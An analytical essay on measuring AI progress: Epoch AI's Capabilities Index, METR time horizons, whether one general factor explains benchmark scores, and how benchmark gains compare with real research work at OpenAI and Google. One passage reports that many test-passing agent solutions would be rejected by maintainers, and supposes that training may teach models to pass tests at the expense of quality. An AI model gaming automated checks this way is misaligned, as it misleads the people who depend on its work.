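Testing directly whether one general ability lies behind the curves would require time horizons for the same models in several domains over several years. Nobody appears to have extended METR's comparison, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary benchmark scores.

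### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI applies the same kind of item response model as Epoch AI's mathematics index, but to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Each model m has one ability, C, for all fields, and each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

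score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty, since a test whose questions are all about equally hard goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a small range of ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

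| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

Unlike METR's time horizon, the ECI infers difficulty from the models' own scores and uses no human times, release dates or training costs.

Models do not all have to take the same tests. If model A took only an old benchmark, model C only a new one, and model B both, then B's two scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, so A and C can be compared. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The index used 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

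The predicted scores depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets both using the same two reference models as in its mathematics index.

One number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for images.

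### From index points to doublings

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

According to Epoch AI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. By that conversion, a gain of 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

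The original paper allows a similar calculation. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and tested it on the rest (R² = 0.85). On the scale they used at the time, the result was

h = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

The horizon doubles whenever C rises by 0.19 units (ln 2 / 3.69). The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so the doubling time is 4.1 months (3.4 to 5.0). The paper's main text gives about five months, but a footnote gives about four, which agrees with the equation.

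These figures do not independently confirm METR's, because the conversion comes from METR's own horizons. The conversion also changes when METR revises those horizons. In METR's January 2026 edition, the horizon doubles six times between GPT-4o, which has an ECI of 128.8, and Claude Opus 4.5, which has 150.0. That is about 3.5 points per doubling. At 14 points a year, the doubling time is then three months, close to METR's 89 days for the period since 2024.

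An index covering many fields predicts software horizons well, which is more informative about whether there is one general ability. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a science test, reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified, a software test, had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, though with only about ten models. If mathematics, science and programming depended on unrelated abilities, we would not expect science questions to predict how long a programming task a model can do.

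### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis look for a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations between tests. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share of the variation is

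(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The first principal component of scores on 12 benchmarks explains 8% of the variance if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, and 81% if every pair has a correlation of 0.79. A large first component therefore mainly shows that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

Recent studies have found that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard and found an average rank correlation of 0.79 across the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses scores from the same company, so the two results are not fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five older tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and science.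 *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers the data behind the ECI.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those in the ECI data from 2023 onwards | About half |
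| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and sets of tests. Epoch AI's share is the lowest, probably in part because its data include video and computer use and because it had to estimate many missing scores.

Mathematics, science and code contribute to the first component about equally. In Krakauer's analysis the five weights are between 0.44 and 0.46, and exactly equal weights would be 0.447. Epoch AI's weights vary more, but not by field:

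| Benchmark | Field | Weight in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot | Code | 0.29 |
| Mock AIME | Mathematics | 0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Mathematics | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code | 0.23 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 0.19 |

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks within and across four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other). The median rank correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a programming benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another programming benchmark does. So far, this fits the single-ability hypothesis better than the alternative.

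### What one factor leaves out

Epoch AI's second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts on a computer, and negative weights to tests of video and visual physics and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". It is only slightly larger than the second component that random data of the same shape would produce.

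Studies disagree about how many factors underlie AI performance. Zhu cites one that found three in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and attributes part of the disagreement to the rules for deciding which factors to count. The *ADELE technical blog* instead attributes it to the tests and models, which it argues are too narrow a sample to reveal the structure of AI abilities.

Zhu's own data supported only one factor by the rule he had chosen in advance. He then left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The three-factor summary's advantage was slightly larger on the other eight benchmarks, but it disappeared when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted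 the data worse. More than one ability seems to matter, but the extra ones improve the predictions only a little.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later models, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that reasoning models separated performance on tests that reward a long search, such as MATH, from performance on tests that reward broad recall.

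But the last group contains only four models, which allow at most three components. The first would therefore explain at least a third of the variation, and usually much more, even if the scores were random. The best models were also close to the maximum score on several of these tests by then, so the small remaining differences could be largely noise. Zhu's 79% comes from a much larger set of recent models on newer benchmarks, which makes a lasting collapse of the general factor unlikely.

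### Indices for single domains

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for science. For the mathematics and software indices, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's ability from its scores in that domain alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

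These indices cannot be used to compare growth in mathematics with growth in code. If typical models reach 50% on an easy mathematics test at a general ECI of 130, and on a hard one at 150, the fit gives the two tests difficulties of 130 and 150, whether the hard one requires slightly more mathematical skill or vastly more. The method therefore makes both domain indices rise at the same long-run pace as the general index.

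Comparing a model's score in one domain with its general ECI can show whether it is unusually strong in that domain. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude scored above their general ECI in software and below it in mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than one point, or under a month of progress at 14 points a year.

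The gap may be smaller because Anthropic started to put more work into mathematics, or because general improvements carried over to it. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Shared release dates

Later models are better at almost everything, and this alone produces high correlations between abilities. Suppose abilities in mathematics and code are unrelated except that both rise by 14 points a year, and that individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between the two abilities would be 0.88 among models released evenly over two years, but 0.10 among models released within the same three months.

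To allow for this, Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. Before the adjustment, the first of his three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share; afterwards, it accounted for 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When he kept only one configuration per model, the fall was 24 points.

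A large general factor remained in both cases, and the rule for counting factors still supported only one. Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment may remove too much, because subtracting the effect of the date also subtracts any real rise in general ability over time.

Size may explain some of the remaining correlation between tests, since large models tend to beat small ones from the same month on most tests. Zhu cites Kearns, who found that correcting for scale on an older leaderboard lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. But if more computation makes a model better at both mathematics and code, the two fields still share a cause, even if the model has no single ability that corresponds to the general factor.

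### Shared training targets

Most developers also choose to build models that can do many things. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all that work because customers demand it.

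AI has sometimes looked like a collection of separate skills and sometimes like one general ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would need such tasks less if skills transferred easily. But even if skills do transfer, developers might buy these tasks as a convenient way to raise general ability.

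Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If the fields advance together only because developers pay for improvements in each one, progress could stay broad for years as long as they keep paying, but a field they neglected would fall further and further behind.

The choice of benchmarks can make a single general ability seem more likely. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without any change in the models. The sample of models is narrow too, since nearly all are general-purpose language models. Adding systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman at one task and cannot do the others, would weaken the correlations between benchmark scores.

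### An ability scale has no natural unit

The shape of the growth curve also depends on assumptions. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This holds only if every benchmark follows the logistic curve in the formula. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others.

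Even with the logistic curve, the same data can show linear or exponential growth. Replace each model's ability C with A = 2^(C/5), and each difficulty D with K = 2^(D/5). The odds that correspond to a predicted score, which were e^(α(C − D)), are now

(A/K)^(7.2α)

The predicted scores don't change, but A doubles with every five points of C, so an ability that rose in a straight line by 14 points a year on C doubles every 4.3 months on A. In the same way, the ECI can rise steadily while the time horizon grows exponentially. The two graphs show much the same progress on different scales, and we can't tell from either whether ability "really" grows exponentially.

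Time horizons partly avoid this problem because hours are a real unit, although twice as many hours does not mean twice the ability.

The evidence for a general factor is less sensitive to how benchmarks are scaled, because it can rest on the models' rankings alone, which don't change when a scale is stretched or compressed. When Zhu repeated his factor analysis with rank correlations, the first factor's share of the common variation rose from 74.5% to 94.5%. The conclusion that models rank similarly across fields is therefore much safer than the conclusion that their general ability grows at a particular rate.

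### Why similar growth rates do not prove a common cause

Doubling times in mathematics and software are both three to four months. A single ability would produce these similar rates if the two fields responded to it equally, but so would separate abilities if developers spent similar and growing amounts on each. Different rates would not rule out a single ability either, because the fields may respond to it differently.

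Changes in the growth rate are more useful than the average rate for testing whether one ability drives progress in both mathematics and code. If one does, an improvement in training should speed up both at about the same time. Epoch AI found that growth in its mathematics index and in METR's software time horizon sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. However, developers applied the new training to mathematics and code together, so two separate abilities could have started improving faster at the same time.

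An experiment could show whether the similar doubling times in programming and mathematics reflect a shared ability or similar effort in each field. A developer could train one copy of a model further on programming alone and another copy, by the same amount, on mathematics alone, then test both copies in both fields. The fields would share an ability if each copy improved about equally in both, whereas improvement only in the field a copy had trained on would mean that the doubling times reflect similar effort.

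Epoch AI proposes a weaker option for outside researchers. They could design a test of something unusual that no developer has trained for, and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. But they do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure that any task is unusual. Tests that the best models fail also attract the most attention, so the well-known examples may make abilities look more separate than they are.

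## Whether the growth carries over to work that benchmarks leave out

A program can easily check answers in mathematics, science questions and code, which is not true of most paid work. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and METR noted in its 2025 comparison that the nine benchmarks hardly test the skills those jobs require. AI performance could therefore improve at similar rates in these three fields while improving much more slowly in most other work.

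### How the choice of benchmarks affects the growth rate

Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, so developers can readily train models on similar ones. METR suspected in 2025 that researchers build benchmarks where models are about to improve, and its own practice fits that suspicion. In January 2026 it acknowledged that it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years, and that most other benchmark developers do the same.

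Such a choice favours fast growth. Suppose all the tasks on a benchmark take a person the same amount of time, the slope is 0.6, and the best score rises from 10% to 80% in two years. The odds of success have grown 36-fold, which corresponds to about six doublings of the horizon, or one every four months. In a field where the horizon doubles once a year, the same rise would take six years. If researchers start benchmarks only where they correctly expect scores to rise this much within two years, all their benchmarks will have doubling times of about four months or less, even if most fields improve much more slowly.

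METR did not know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was, or whether it was a constant factor or would widen every year because the growth rates differed.

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways their tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list in his critique. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be and how much it can depend on value judgements. None of the tasks involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on the messier tasks.

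One of the benchmark's longest tasks is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without duplicates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average and that the specification runs to 3,000 words. In a company, somebody would first have to work out the rules in that specification, which the benchmark does not test.

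### Judging the work as a whole

A solution can pass a task's automatic check and still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified solutions by recent AI agents. In a separate study, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically rather than algorithmically.

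Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of its passing solutions. By the maintainers' standard it succeeds 40% of the time, and at a slope of 0.6 its horizon is about an eighth as long. Growth measured by that standard would be faster if newer models wrote acceptable code more often, and slower if training had taught models to pass tests at the expense of quality. Telling which has happened would require results for older agents too.

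METR's warning about overestimating agents applies when they are used without more elicitation or human feedback. If a maintainer explains what is wrong, the agent may produce an acceptable version on its second attempt, so the gap could be smaller in everyday use.

### Tasks that need judgement

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

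METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks competent work and staff would use only something better.

The ratings suggest that models are improving at designing evaluations, but they do not give a doubling time, because "borderline" has no unit and two ratings a year apart cannot show whether growth is exponential. METR could time researchers on design tasks that take from an hour to several weeks, then have experts accept or reject the models' attempts at the same tasks. That would produce a time horizon, but each data point would take hours of expert marking, and experts might disagree about what to accept.

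METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but thinks a fuller understanding needs much more work. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers likewise consider AI worse than themselves at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They say people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training specialists said they had developed ideas jointly with an agent. OpenAI says high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote for its researchers in August.

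### OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff

OpenAI has also measured how coding agents do on tasks that weren't designed as tests. In September 2026, it used an AI agent to classify whether coding agents had done what its researchers asked. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed a human to intervene at least once.

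OpenAI extended the series in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed much of the work that is hardest to judge, so data from real use can also over-represent checkable tasks. The classifier may miss some failures too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

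Agents succeeded more often at some work that is hard to check automatically than at work that is easier to check. From August to October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar, although a program can test infrastructure code much more easily than it can judge a message to colleagues. iXBT reports a finer breakdown, in which agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 29% of the time at building environments for training and testing models. However, the communication tasks may be shorter, and a classifier may be more likely to pass poor prose than a test is to pass faulty code.

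Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covered only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam converts both companies' results into 80% horizons and compares them with the horizons he predicts from benchmarks. To make these predictions, he converts each model's ECI score into a METR horizon, with every five points doubling the horizon.

| | OpenAI | Google |
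|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on staff's tasks | About 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment | About 9 minutes |
| How many times longer the benchmark-based estimate is | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark-based estimate these figures imply | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use, so the unadjusted gap is wider than 33-fold.

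The benchmark horizons in this comparison are extrapolated, because METR has not published horizons for these models, but the gap exists even without extrapolation. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, was about 4 hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America.

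### How much of the gap comes from the yardstick

One reply to Naam is that the two sets of human times are for people who differ in how well they know the code. METR timed contractors who were new to each project, whereas an OpenAI researcher who asks an agent to change familiar code could often have made the change much faster than a newcomer.

Naam argues that the gaps are too large to explain this way, even if experts are ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or about seven months of progress at four months per doubling. The 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found between contractors and its own maintainers would leave a gap of 1.8- to 6.6-fold.

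This reply holds only if the companies' estimates describe an expert who knows the code. OpenAI defines its groups by "the estimated time a human would take", which could equally mean a typical programmer, and in that case the correction would be much smaller. Ordinary differences between METR's participants would not explain the gap either, since ErnestScribbler found that an error of that size changes horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

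The other reply is that real requests can be ambiguous or impossible. If a share f of requests cannot succeed whatever the agent does, the success rate becomes

p = (1 − f) · σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where h is the horizon on the requests that can succeed. Suppose f is 15%. To reach 80% overall, an agent must then solve 94% of the possible requests, and at a slope of 0.6 this makes its measured 80% horizon about a fifth as long. The 50% horizon becomes only a third shorter. If f is 20% or more, no agent can have an 80% horizon on tasks of any length.

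Impossible requests should be much rarer among METR's tasks than in real work, so an 80% horizon is a strict measure on real work. Naam adjusts for this problem and reports that his overall conclusions change little with the size of the adjustment.

### Whether real work is improving more slowly

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. If both horizons grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would matter little in the long run, because it is only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The data for Google cover only one period, so they cannot confirm that the gap is widening.

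OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The two groups of tasks differ in length by a factor of two, so their success rates determine METR's logistic curve for March and for October. This assumes that typical tasks in the groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
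| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Growth on researchers' tasks is fairly close to that on software benchmarks when measured at 50% success, but at 80% it is almost as slow as for Tesla's driving software. The rates differ because the curve of success against task length became flatter. Agents improved more on long tasks than the March curve would predict from their gains on shorter ones, which held back the estimated 80% horizon. The October value is close to Naam's partly by luck, since his includes an adjustment and the October value is extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more.

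The 19-month figure is uncertain because the fall in slope from 0.69 to 0.46 could be due to chance unless each percentage comes from roughly 1,700 sessions or more. If the slope was 0.6 in both months, the horizon doubled every 3.3 to 4 months at every success rate.

Impossible requests would also distort the trend. If they made up 15% of the total in both months, the 80% horizon on the remaining requests would have grown from 17 minutes to just over half an hour, doubling about every seven months. The 15% is only an illustration, but a modest share of impossible requests can account for much of the apparent slow growth in the 80% horizon.

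OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved, according to iXBT. Researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder tasks that would take a person just as long, which lowers the success rate and makes progress look too slow. METR avoids this problem by testing all models on a common set of tasks. Staff may also have learned to write clearer requests, which would raise the success rate and make progress look too fast.

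OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which at five points per doubling gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. Growth on researchers' tasks was slower at 50% success, with a doubling time of 5 months, but two groups of tasks over seven months are too little data to establish that the difference is real. The evidence for slower growth is stronger at high reliability, but it also depends most there on assumptions about the requests.

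METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this finding applies at least to the kinds of tasks that METR can easily measure, so it does not contradict Naam.

### Reliability and narrowness

Reliability is central to Marcus's objections in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to METR's May 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview. He argues that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliability at all, although unreliable output is the main problem with generative AI. He points out that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at an 80% success rate, and more at 95%.

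METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. It has not measured a 99% horizon because this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. METR's expectation is reasonable for its own suite, but OpenAI's data make it less certain for real work, where the 80% horizon may have grown much more slowly.

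How much reliability matters depends on the use. A researcher who runs an agent overnight and checks the result in the morning can benefit even if the agent succeeds only 50% of the time, provided checking takes much less time than doing the work. A company that sends the output straight to customers usually needs a higher success rate.

Marcus's other main objection is that the graph covers only software development. He suspects that recent progress owes much to code interpreters, verification and the software around the models, which help most where answers can be formally checked. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* acknowledged a similar limit in March 2025, when models could not reliably do even relatively low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

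His example of a task outside the graph is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot. This example is weak because Gemini 1.5 Pro could already answer two-thirds of multiple-choice questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes in METR's 2025 comparison, although a discussion demands more than choosing an answer. He also guessed that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid online work. A low score there would be better evidence of narrowness, but his figure was only a prediction.

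Marcus adds that few exponential processes continue indefinitely, and compares forecasts from the graph to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doing so until university. METR has seen no slowdown that would justify fitting a curve that levels off, and explains that such a fit would be unstable because small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. The existing data therefore cannot show when growth will end, which limits long forecasts of either continued growth or a plateau.

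### Whether slower domains catch up

Work that AI does badly now may follow the same path as mathematics and code after a delay. Computer use is the best evidence for this, because its horizons in 2025 were about two years behind those of other domains but doubled at a similar rate. Progress on longer tasks at OpenAI also followed progress on shorter ones, with agents doing better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

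AI's judgement may also be catching up, since METR's ratings of evaluation designs have risen. iXBT quotes an OpenAI pre-training specialist who still feels better than AI at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but is not at all sure that this will last long.

However, computer use and research at an AI company are favourable cases. Software can check the results of many computer tasks, and developers have strong reasons to improve agents that help with their own research. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in mathematics and programming may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Fields without easy checks could therefore have longer doubling times as well as shorter horizons.

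Physical work is an even harder test. METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. One measurement isn't enough to tell how fast that horizon is growing, but reaching an eight-hour day would take nearly eight doublings. That would take less than three years at four months per doubling, or about 13 years at the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's driving software.

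The skills at which AI improves most slowly may matter more than the average. METR expects the date at which AI could automate AI research, or the wider economy, to depend on progress in the last skills that people have to supply. If a research project needs ten skills and models improve quickly at nine, people will still have to supply the tenth, however long the horizon for the other nine becomes.
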